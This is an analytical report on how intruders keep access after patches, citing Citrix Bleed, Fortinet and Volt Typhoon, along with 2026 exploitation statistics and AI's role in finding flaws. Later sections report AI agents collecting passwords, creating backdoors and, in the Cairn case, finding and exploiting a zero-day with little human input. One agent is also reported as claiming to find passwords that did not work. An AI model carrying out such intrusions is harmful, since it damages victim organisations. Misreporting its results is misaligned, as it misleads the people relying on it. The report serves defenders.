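Attackers don't need a flaw in the software if they can steal a password. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing one can log in and download whatever that employee is allowed to see.

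## Access that remains after the flaw is fixed

An attacker who breaks in through a flaw can steal passwords that still work after the owner installs the patch. Patching doesn't change who can log in, so the criminal group's administrator account at the shipping firm also kept working.

Fixing the flaw ends an intruder's access only if the intruder gained no other way in, or if the owner finds and removes whatever the intruder left behind.

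### How an intruder stops needing the flaw

An intruder can steal session tokens as well as passwords. A session token is a code that a server gives a user's browser at login so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. The server treats anyone who presents the token as that user. An intruder can also install a backdoor (hidden software that lets them back in), alter a device's firmware, or use the first machine to reach others on the same network.

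| What the intruder has | Why patching doesn't remove it | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | They work through the normal login | Changing every password the intruder could have copied |
| A stolen session token | The server still accepts it | Ending all open sessions |
| An added account | It works like any other account | Finding and deleting it |
| Hidden software | The patch changes only the faulty program | Rebuilding the machine from a clean copy |
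| Altered firmware | It is stored outside the operating system | Reinstalling the firmware from a trusted source, or replacing the device |
| Control of other machines | Those machines may never have had the flaw | Investigating and cleaning the whole network |

The owner usually doesn't know which of these an intruder has used, and missing even one can let the intruder return. If there are five ways back in and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each, they have only a 59% chance of finding all five. The order of the cleanup also matters, because new passwords achieve little while hidden software is still recording what people type.

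Altered firmware is especially hard to remove. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malicious software that a Russian espionage group had written to the chip that starts a computer. It survived reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the hard drive. But intruders can also stay for years using only valid passwords.

### Sessions that outlived the Citrix patch

Many companies use Citrix's NetScaler devices to let employees log in remotely. In 2023, a flaw in these devices, later called Citrix Bleed, let an outsider read parts of the devices' memory, including session tokens. An attacker with a stolen token could take over an employee's session without a password or the second proof of identity that many companies require, such as a code from a phone.

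Citrix found the flaw itself and released a patch on 10 October 2023, when it had no sign that anyone was exploiting it. But attackers had been using the flaw since late August, about six weeks before the patch, according to Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023).

Mandiant then found that attackers were still breaking into organisations that had installed the patch, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The update closed the flaw but did not end sessions that were already open, so stolen tokens still worked. A week after the patch came out, Mandiant published instructions for ending every session.

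Ending the sessions took only a few commands, but finding out whether anyone had used a stolen session was much harder. Mandiant knew of no logs or other traces of the theft on the devices. It advised owners to consider changing the passwords of everyone who connected through a vulnerable device, as a precaution. It also advised owners who found a backdoor to rebuild the device from a clean copy and check that their backup didn't contain it.

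CISA's *#StopRansomware* describes how criminals working with LockBit, a ransomware group, used the flaw to enter Boeing's parts and distribution business. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By late November CISA had warned almost 300 organisations that they were running vulnerable devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Comcast, the US cable company, found on 25 October that intruders had been in its systems from 16 to 19 October. They may have taken the data of almost 36 million customers, according to TechRadar's *Xfinity admits data breach may have affected 36 million customers*. Comcast had not yet secured its devices during the intrusion, so this was a case of slow patching, but it shows how much data an intruder may be able to take in four days.

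Sessions normally expire, so a stolen token gives an intruder only temporary access unless they use it to get a longer-lasting way in. CISA warns that attackers used the hijacked sessions to collect passwords and move to other machines.

### Access left on patched Fortinet devices

On 10 April 2025 Fortinet, which makes firewalls and other security devices, revealed that an intruder had kept access to devices after their owners patched them. The intruder had entered through three known flaws, the oldest from 2022, and then added a link in a publicly readable folder to the rest of the device's files. The patches did not remove this link (Mankowski, 2025, *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access*).

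The link let the intruder read files but not change them. Those files could include the device's settings, which often contain passwords. Earlier in 2025, someone had published settings files from more than 15,000 Fortinet firewalls, including passwords for administrators and remote users. The files probably came from attacks on a different flaw from 2022.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for compromised machines, first counted 14,000 devices with the link. By mid-April its count had risen to 16,620, according to SC Media's *Toll of symlink backdoor-compromised Fortinet devices increases*. Austria had up to 840. France's national response team had seen compromises dating from early 2023, so some intruders may have had access for about two years.

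Austria's response team learned of the problem from a third party at the start of 2025 and began warning owners in February, two months before the public announcement. Fortinet also identified affected customers from data their devices sent back, and emailed them. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit old FortiGate vulnerabilities, use symlink trick to retain limited access* (2025) reports that Fortinet had already released a signature to detect and remove the link, but it worked only on devices whose owners had licensed and turned on the required feature.

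New versions of the device's software removed the link automatically. Fortinet still told owners to treat the device as compromised, reset every user's password and revoke the device's certificates, the digital credentials that prove its identity. Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a forensic investigation before any reset, which could destroy evidence that the intruder had gone further into the network.

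In February 2026, Fortinet's *SSL-VPN Symlink Persistence Patch Bypass* (2026) disclosed a way around the new software's protection on devices that an attacker had already compromised. The bypass affected every version in three older product lines, including versions that Fortinet had recommended in April 2025. Owners of those devices had to move to a newer line to get the complete fix.

### Volt Typhoon's ordinary logins

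Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China, which denies involvement. In February 2024 US agencies reported that it had kept access to some organisations' networks for at least five years. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

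The group usually enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or other device that faces the internet. Some of these flaws are zero-days, but many already have patches. Once inside, it looks for an administrator's password and then connects through the organisation's remote-access system, as an employee would. It rarely installs malicious software and instead uses the administration tools already on the machines. In some cases it may have avoided logging in outside normal working hours.

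The group keeps its collection of passwords up to date as users change them. It copies a network's database of all users' scrambled passwords, then tries to work out the originals on its own computers. It probably copied this database from three servers over four years at one victim, and did so twice in nine months at another. Changing passwords every year will not keep out an intruder who can steal the new ones.

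The group also moves beyond the device it entered through. At a water utility, it spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server next to the industrial control systems. That server held saved connection details for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Patching the original device would not have ended the group's access to the server or the details saved on it.

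One victim, a small Massachusetts utility called Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, has let others describe its case in public. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intrusion began in February 2023 and came to light that November. The intruders got in through a firewall flaw that was already a year old, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade magazine's article.

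Littleton was already installing network monitoring from the security company Dragos when the intrusion came to light, and the utility and Dragos then sped up the installation. The monitoring showed the intruders moving between machines using file-sharing and remote-control features common in office networks. To remove the intruders, the utility changed its network layout, according to a Dragos case study that also promotes the company's product.

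According to MITRE's summary, the separation between Littleton's office and control networks protected the control systems. But Dragos lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems, so the separation was probably incomplete. The intruders still collected information about the control systems.

CISA's instructions for removing Volt Typhoon show how much more work this is than patching. An organisation should assume that the intruders have every password on its network, and then:

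1. disconnect the network from the internet, or at least stop all non-essential traffic
2. reset the passwords of all users and all built-in accounts
3. check the settings of routers, firewalls and similar devices for changes, and update their firmware
4. reconnect only when its leaders are confident that the intruders are gone

The password for the account that signs the network's login tickets needs to be reset twice, because the system keeps the previous password as well as the current one. After only one reset, an intruder who knows the old password could still use it.

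Governments can also attack the equipment that intruders rely on. Volt Typhoon hid its connections by passing them through hijacked home and office routers, many of them too old to receive updates. Defense One's *How the FBI hamstrung a Chinese hacker group* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the group's software from hundreds of these routers. That disrupted the group's connections but did not change any passwords at utilities. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CISA and its foreign partners warned that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups were still using networks of hijacked devices.

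### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median for espionage was 122 days, and the average for intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network devices, was 393 days.

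The overall median is short partly because ransomware groups have to contact their victims to get paid. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Across all cases, 52% of victims first detected the intrusion themselves, up from 43% a year earlier, and the rest heard about it from the attackers or an outside organisation.

Some long intrusions don't involve a software flaw. North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false identities also had a median dwell time of 122 days, and Mandiant thinks these cases and espionage explain much of the increase from 11 days to 14.

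These figures cover only intrusions that somebody found and asked Mandiant to investigate. RAND's researchers could account for zero-days that were still secret because they had a list of them, but nobody has such a list for undiscovered intrusions. Better detection can raise the median, because an organisation that starts looking may find an intruder who has been there since 2021.

Even if the median intrusion lasts 14 days, most current intruders can have been inside for much longer. Suppose 100 intrusions begin every month, and defenders find 95 of them after two weeks while the other five last five years. Multiplying the monthly rate by the duration gives the number under way at any time, which is about 44 short intrusions and 300 long ones. The long ones make up 87% of intrusions in progress, although they are only 5% of new ones.

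Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If they find an intruder who has been there for 393 days, they can't tell how the intruder got in or what else the intruder reached. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also reports that backdoors on network devices routinely survive restarts and standard clean-up. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers, and have little storage for evidence.

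### What AI changes for intruders and defenders

Staying in a network takes ongoing work. Volt Typhoon returns to the same organisations over several years to check its access and steal new passwords, so the number of networks it can stay in depends partly on how many staff it has. If each network takes two days of one person's time every three months, that person can look after about 30. If AI agents cut this to two hours, the same person could look after about 260. But more frequent visits would leave more traces, and an agent could reveal itself by making mistakes.

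There is some evidence that AI can do this work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in the campaign, including collecting passwords and creating backdoors, though it sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. The campaign shows that AI can help an intruder set up continued access, but not that it can maintain that access for years.

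Mandiant also found malware that looked for AI programming tools on a victim's computer and used them to search for login tokens. A stolen token for a code-hosting service could still let an intruder into that service after the owner had cleaned the computer. Still, Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and organisational failures.

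Criminals have become much faster at passing on access. In 2022 the median time between one group getting into a network and a second group gaining access was more than eight hours. In 2025 it was 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial break-in instead of selling the access later, so the speedup doesn't seem to be an effect of AI. Defenders who take an hour to respond to a minor alert may now face a more dangerous group by then.

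AI could help defenders most with intruders who use valid passwords, because finding them means checking a lot of activity that is nearly all innocent. If a company has 10,000 logins a day and its monitoring wrongly flags 0.5% of them, its staff have 50 false alarms to check each day. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, or the full-time work of two people. An AI agent could check every alarm first and pass on only the few that still look suspicious.

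An AI system can examine logins only if the firewall recorded them and the company hasn't deleted the logs, for example after 90 days. AI can help check accounts and settings after an intrusion, but someone still has to decide whether to disconnect a power company from the internet.

There is little evidence that AI is already helping defenders in this way. Mandiant says that security teams use AI, but doesn't measure how much sooner it helps them find intruders. More victims detected intrusions themselves, but that could have other causes, such as better monitoring. These figures also cover 2025, before Mythos Preview, and Mandiant won't publish its annual figures for 2026 until 2027.

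### Where a brief exploit gives lasting access

Suppose an attacker has an exploit that works for one month and uses it to enter 100 networks before their owners patch. The table shows how many of those networks the attacker could still access later if defenders removed intruders at a constant rate that matched Mandiant's figures.

| Dwell time used | After 90 days | After one year | After two years |
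|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 days (all intrusions) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of 122 days (espionage) | 60 | 13 | 2 |
| Average of 393 days (BRICKSTORM) | 80 | 40 | 16 |

So a month with a working exploit could give a skilled espionage group more than a year of access to dozens of networks. The true numbers may be higher, because the calculation assumes that defenders eventually find every intruder and remove them the same day. A less careful group would lose nearly all of its access within three months.

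The exploit would be much less useful against a company that collects its logs in one place, keeps them for more than a year and has people who investigate unusual logins. It would also be less useful against owners who often rebuild their machines from clean copies, unless the intruder has stolen passwords that work elsewhere. Access lasts longest when the intruder can use an unmonitored firewall, router or similar device and the owner lacks the staff to search the rest of the network.

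Small utilities often fit that description. In early 2026 Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said that Volt Typhoon was still active and that the US and other NATO countries had compromised sites that "we will never find". According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, he thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but many water utilities will probably never be able to. Lee's company sells the monitoring that such utilities lack, so he has an interest in stressing the danger. But Littleton was already installing that kind of monitoring when it found its intruders after about 300 days, and a utility without it could take much longer.

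## What attackers have exploited so far

If AI bug-finding has greatly helped attackers, they should be exploiting more flaws in real attacks. Monthly disclosures of flaws roughly doubled from January to August 2026. The number of known exploited vulnerabilities also rose, but estimates of the increase range from 10% to 67%. These counts mostly cover flaws that defenders found and published, so they are much weaker evidence about flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

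### How much exploitation has risen

VulnCheck keeps the broader of the two main counts of exploited flaws, adding a flaw when any of a wide range of sources reports an attack that used it. Garrity found that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. The additions equalled 1.4% of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

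VulnCheck's list includes flaws of any age, so the 1.4% is not the share of new flaws that attackers have used. Of the 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year before the earliest evidence of an attack. Attackers may likewise not use some of the flaws published in early 2026 until 2027 or later.

A September 2026 analysis by Google Threat Intelligence Group shows a much faster rise. Exploited flaws went from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in January to August 2026, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the totals for exploited flaws as 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

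| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–June 2026 | January–August 2026 |
| Exploited flaws | 495 | 141 |
| Average per month | 83 | 18 |
| Increase | 10% on the previous half-year | 67% on the 2025 monthly average |
| Compared with newly disclosed flaws | 1.4% | 0.23% |

VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws grows almost five times as fast as Google's because it draws on so many sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. Two of the six busiest were Patchstack and Wordfence, which catalogue flaws in WordPress add-ons. Google relies on its own research and public reports it considers reliable. The difference is especially clear for AI products, such as programs for building AI agents. VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in them in six months, while Google had confirmed only a handful in eight months.

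The companies also use different starting points, but this explains little. VulnCheck listed about 880 flaws in 2025, so its monthly average rose by 12%, close to the 10% it reports.

Google's figures include July and August, after VulnCheck's study ended, but the two extra months don't seem to explain much either. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges VulnCheck's list with CISA's and others, shows 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026. That is about 84 a month, hardly more than VulnCheck's monthly rate for the first six.

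So the total number of exploited flaws has probably grown slowly, while the smaller group that Google tracks has grown quickly. CISA's list, which is also short, has grown quickly too. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 flaws added in 2026 by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. A few manufacturers can affect the total on a list this short, and Cisco's flaws alone rose from 7 to 22.

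The exploited flaws that Google tracks have also become more serious. In the first eight months of 2026, Google counted 75 that it rated high-risk, up from 28 in all of 2025, or about four times as many per month.

### Mostly flaws that already had a fix

Google counted an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, calls this increase marginal, although it is more than a third. Much of it came in August, when Google counted 22. The other seven months averaged about nine, and one busy month is not enough to establish a trend.

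Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 N-days a month in 2025 and seven a month in 2026. N-days nearly tripled from a low starting point and accounted for more than half of the total increase. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and public descriptions of flaws than to have it look for new ones, but the counts don't show how anyone built an exploit.

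If they are right, the main effect of AI on attacks so far has been to make late patching more dangerous.

These lists all count exploited flaws, not attacks. Citrix Bleed, which exposed hundreds of organisations, counts as one flaw, and so does a mistake in an obscure WordPress add-on that somebody tried to exploit once. The number of victims could therefore double without changing the count.

In early 2026, intruders most often got in by exploiting a flaw, at 38% of the total, ahead of tricking people, according to the *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* from Rapid7, a security company. Rapid7 takes this as a sign that AI has made exploiting flaws easier than deceiving employees. But the share would also rise if attackers deceived fewer people. The figures also predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April.

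### A small share of a growing total

The number of exploited flaws can grow even if attackers use only about 1% of those published, a figure often cited by people who think the danger is exaggerated. If people publish 50,000 flaws in a year and attackers use 1.4% of them, attackers exploit 700. If people publish 100,000 the next year, the same share would be 1,400, and even a 1% share would be 1,000.

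The number of exploited flaws determines how many emergency patches an office has to install, whatever happens to the share. If 2% of those flaws are in software the office uses, it would go from 14 emergencies a year to 28.

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's published total had reached 100,000. Less than two months earlier, experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year, according to The Record. If VulnCheck's 1.4% held for those 100,000, its list would gain 1,400 flaws, compared with about 880 in 2025. Google's 0.23% would give 230.

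Both results are rough, because the share of CVEs that were exploited had been falling as the total grew. If exploited flaws had kept pace with new CVEs in the first half of 2026, they would have risen by 45%, and VulnCheck would have added about 650 to its list instead of 495. The difference of about 155 could be flaws that attackers haven't used yet, or flaws that nobody will ever find worth using.

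The number of published flaws can also grow for administrative reasons. According to Zero Day Clock, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so some flaws that would once have gone unrecorded now get one. That lowers the share of flaws that are exploited without making anyone safer. For this reason, the site shows the published and exploited counts side by side and does not divide one by the other.

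The number of serious flaws is a better guide to the danger than the total. Woollacott reports that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August and were still only 3% of all disclosures. But they made up 53% of the flaws that Google saw attackers use in 2026. If high-risk disclosures averaged 240 a month, about midway between the January and August figures, attackers used roughly 4% of them and 0.1% of the rest. At those rates, a few thousand more high-risk flaws would matter more than a hundred thousand minor ones.

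### Flaws that defenders found with AI

Attackers could also prefer the flaws that AI finds. To check, Garrity combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list kept by researchers at Berkeley. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, or 1.3%. The 14 included flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and ProFTPD, a file-transfer server. Only one came from Project Glasswing, which had by then led to 126 published CVEs.

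Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit a flaw if AI found it, since they have exploited 1.3% of AI-found flaws and 1.4% of flaws overall. The comparison slightly overstates the relative risk of other flaws, though, because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years, while most of the AI-found ones were probably recent.

A comparison with recent flaws gives a slightly different result. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, and at most about 350 of the exploited flaws were less than a year old. So attackers had exploited no more than about 1% of the new flaws by the end of June. At that rate, they would have exploited 10 or 11 of the 1,061 flaws found by AI. They exploited 14, but the difference is too small to tell whether AI-found flaws are more attractive to attackers.

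There is some reason to expect flaws found by AI to be more dangerous than others. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers pointing their AI tools at important systems. A person who searched only those systems without AI might find similarly dangerous flaws.

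One of the 14 was in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to control their computers from a distance. An AI research agent called Hacktron found the flaw, which let someone without an account run commands on the system. Within four days of the flaw's publication in February 2026, Google saw one group of attackers using it. Five more groups followed within the week. They stole data and installed malicious software.

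Customers who patched within three days would have done so before any of the attacks Google saw. Those who took longer were probably worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

### What the counts leave out

The main weakness of this evidence is that defenders found and disclosed all 1,061 flaws in Garrity's study. The 1.3% therefore measures how often attackers use flaws that defenders have found with AI, not how many flaws attackers have found using AI themselves.

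Garrity's figure would probably still be 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%, even if attackers had used AI to find 1,000 zero-days and kept them secret. None of those flaws would get a CVE number while they stayed secret. If attackers then used 200 of them and defenders noticed 20, those 20 would join the list of exploited flaws, but they probably wouldn't count as AI-found, because attackers don't credit their tools.

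Public records of the flaws defenders find with AI are incomplete too. CVE records have no standard label for flaws found with AI, and companies that run cloud services often fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number. Google says that public data therefore undercounts the flaws AI has found.

Whether anyone notices an attack also depends on how widely the attacker uses the exploit. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines on the internet, called canaries, to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on its canaries using 61 of the 495 flaws, only 12 of which were on CISA's list. Canaries are good at catching attackers who try an exploit on every machine they can find, but they will probably miss a spy who targets only a few ministries.

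Criminals who demand money have to reveal themselves to their victims. According to John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), their best option with a zero-day is therefore to attack many targets quickly. The lists are more likely to miss slow, quiet use of zero-days.

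Estimates of past zero-day use can also change when people discover earlier incidents, as Google Threat Intelligence Group warns about its own numbers in its review of the zero-days exploited in 2025. If a spy began using a flaw in August 2026 and nobody notices until 2029, Google's count for that month will be too low until then.

### Attackers' own use of AI

In May 2026, Google described what it believed was the first known case of criminals using a zero-day exploit developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had worked together on a flaw in a popular open-source system, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. The flaw would have let them bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

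Google inferred from the exploit's code that AI was involved. The comments explained far more than a programmer's normally would, the code included a made-up severity rating for the flaw, and its style resembled that of other AI-written programs. As far as Google has said, it had no record of anyone asking an AI model to write the exploit. It did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

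These signs are good evidence that AI helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. However, the login code trusted something it shouldn't have, and language models are good at finding logic bugs like this.

The criminals had planned a large attack. Google told the software's maker about the flaw. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says its discovery of the flaw "may have prevented" the attack. If so, the criminals lost their zero-day before they could use it much. Hultquist thinks there are "probably many more" zero-days that AI helped to find, but nobody has a way to count them.

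The evidence of AI use is also indirect in attacks on MiCollab, Mitel's workplace communications product. The consulting firm Accenture found that hackers had exploited flaws in the product before Mitel published its advisory, and judged that AI had probably helped them. Kovacs (2026), in *Mitel MiCollab Zero-Days Exploited in Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks*, reports that the attackers stole data, apparently to extort money, and that CISA added five of the flaws to its list.

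There is more direct evidence that AI can exploit flaws others have already found. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), one of the AI agent systems that Google described in November exploited patched flaws without human input. Google had reported in May that a North Korean military group was using AI to test thousands of exploits. These cases fit the rise in N-days, but they are too few to show how much of it AI caused.

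Amazon reported the clearest case of attackers' AI finding a new flaw. On 10 September 2026, its threat researchers found a server running Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents to break into computer systems. The person running it had left the control panel on the internet without a password, so Amazon could read the instructions and a history of what the agents had done.

The operator chose universities in East Asia as targets and told the agents to get control of a system, but let the agents decide how. Much of what they tried failed, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026). One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, the agents tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations.

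The attackers succeeded only with MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to label medical scans. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that they took about 11 minutes to find a flaw that let them write files where they shouldn't have been able to. In a separate session, they used it to take full control of the server. MONAI Label doesn't require a login unless its owner turns that on, and its latest release was in 2024. It was therefore a much easier target than Chrome or Firefox, where thousands of people look for flaws.

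The logs leave little doubt that AI agents found and used the flaw. Amazon inferred with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it could find no fix or earlier mention of it. Amazon was only moderately confident that the operator was linked to China, based on the language of the instructions, the time zone and the targets. It also believes the agents got into a second university the same way, but hasn't confirmed it.

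The agents used this flaw in September, but it wasn't publicly recorded until it received a CVE number in November. CISA had added it to its list by 24 November, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). If the operator had set a password on the control panel, the flaw might still be uncounted. The maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October, but a month later they still had not released a fixed version.

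## What a head start is worth

Attackers found the MONAI Label flaw with Cairn, a free program, so MONAI Label's developers could have run the same search first. If both sides have equally good tools, defenders may have the advantage in the end. Until then, whoever gets a better tool first has a head start, and an attacker might use that time to do permanent damage.

### When both sides search harder

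*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) was published seven years before AI bug-finding tools became common. It examines what happens when an attacker and a defender both put more effort into a conflict, and one of its two main examples is the search for software flaws.

In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D of them at random, and the attacker keeps only the flaws the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker holds A × (N − D)/N zero-days on average. The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws.

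| Flaws the defender finds | Attacker's zero-days with equal effort | Attacker's zero-days with triple the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 27 |
| 30 | 21 | 63 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so searching harder mostly gives the attacker more zero-days. If they search equally hard, the number of zero-days peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, and then falls. Once the defender finds 90 flaws, the attacker gains only one more zero-day by tripling its effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. An army can go around half a wall, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its usefulness.

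The model has three stated assumptions, and evidence from 2026 bears on each. The first is that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might make the finds overlap more, which would help the defender, and the duplicate reports Linux receives suggest they were right. The second is that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers do, so a defender can't reach 100 and stay there. The third is that finds grow in proportion to effort until none are left. In practice later flaws are harder to find, so the defender needs more effort to reach the favourable part of the table, though the overall pattern stays the same.

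In the model, a flaw also becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits 2026 the least. Suppose a defender finds 90 of the 100 flaws but maintainers fix only 12% of those, the share of Anthropic's reports that had been fixed by November. That removes about 11 flaws. An attacker who also finds 90 can then use about 80 of them, rather than the nine in the model.

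Better tools on both sides can shift the advantage from defender to attacker. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers whose activity grows until defenders discover the flaw and patch it. In its starting case, attacker activity grows at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed the growth rate, so the expected number of exploits stays finite, at 34.

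Doubling both sides' capabilities in the model more than triples the attackers' net growth rate, to 0.55, but only doubles the discovery rate, to 0.50. Patching is now much faster, at 1.20, but defenders discover flaws too slowly to keep up, and the expected number of exploits has no limit. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that knowing both sides get the same AI isn't enough to predict who benefits.

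Attackers may also search less if they expect to lose what they find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search as a race in which the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides whether to compete. Suppose an exploit earns a criminal group $100,000 a month until someone repairs the flaw. If the group has an even chance of finding the flaw first and repairs take six months, the search is worth about $300,000. If the defenders search four times as fast as the group and repair the flaw in two weeks, the search is worth about $10,000. A search that costs $50,000 would then lose the group money, although a spy who badly wants to get into one ministry might still pay for it.

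### What sets the length of a lead

The access an attacker gains from a head start in finding flaws can last longer than the head start itself. Suppose a government has a model that finds flaws no other model can, and everyone else gets a comparable one 150 days later. Defenders then take 30 days to find and report a particular flaw, the maker takes 60 days to fix it, and owners take 43 days to patch half of the machines. The government can use the flaw against half of its original targets for at least 283 days, almost twice the length of its head start.

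If defenders get the model first, they have to find the flaws, fix them and install the patches before attackers get a comparable model. With the same assumed head start of 150 days, the next table shows how many machines are still vulnerable when it ends, depending on when the software maker releases the fix.

| Fix released on | Owners patch half the remaining machines every 3 days | Every 43 days |
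|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | almost none open | 14% open |
| Day 90 | almost none open | 38% open |
| Day 140 | 10% open | 85% open |
| After day 150 | all open | all open |

Five months is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, as long as the maker fixes the flaw, but it may be too short for a county office even if the maker fixes it fairly quickly. The defenders' lead is also shorter than it appears in the table, because attackers can study each patch with the weaker models they already have.

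### How fast the ability spread in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on computers its developer controls. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held" by December.

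| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attacks on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Attacks on a simulated network | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

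The gap between the leading laboratories was shorter, at least on some tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026 and were well ahead of the previous trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But Mythos Preview fully exploited about ten times as many flaws in Chrome's V8 engine as GPT-5.5. A rival can therefore match the leader at breaking into a network but be far behind at building difficult exploits.

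Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed the same difference in July, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested it. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 got full code execution with none of the 41 V8 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. But K3 took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to complete, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only three months earlier.

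A one-in-ten success rate is more useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company gets hacked than to a spy who wants a particular one. The criminal could try 100 similar networks and expect about ten successes. The spy has a 90% chance of failing, and may alert the company. The Last Ones is also an easy target, because it has no staff watching for intruders, its builders deliberately included a way in, and the model starts with access to the network.

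K3 solved only 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, but K3.1 Pro, released three months later, solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

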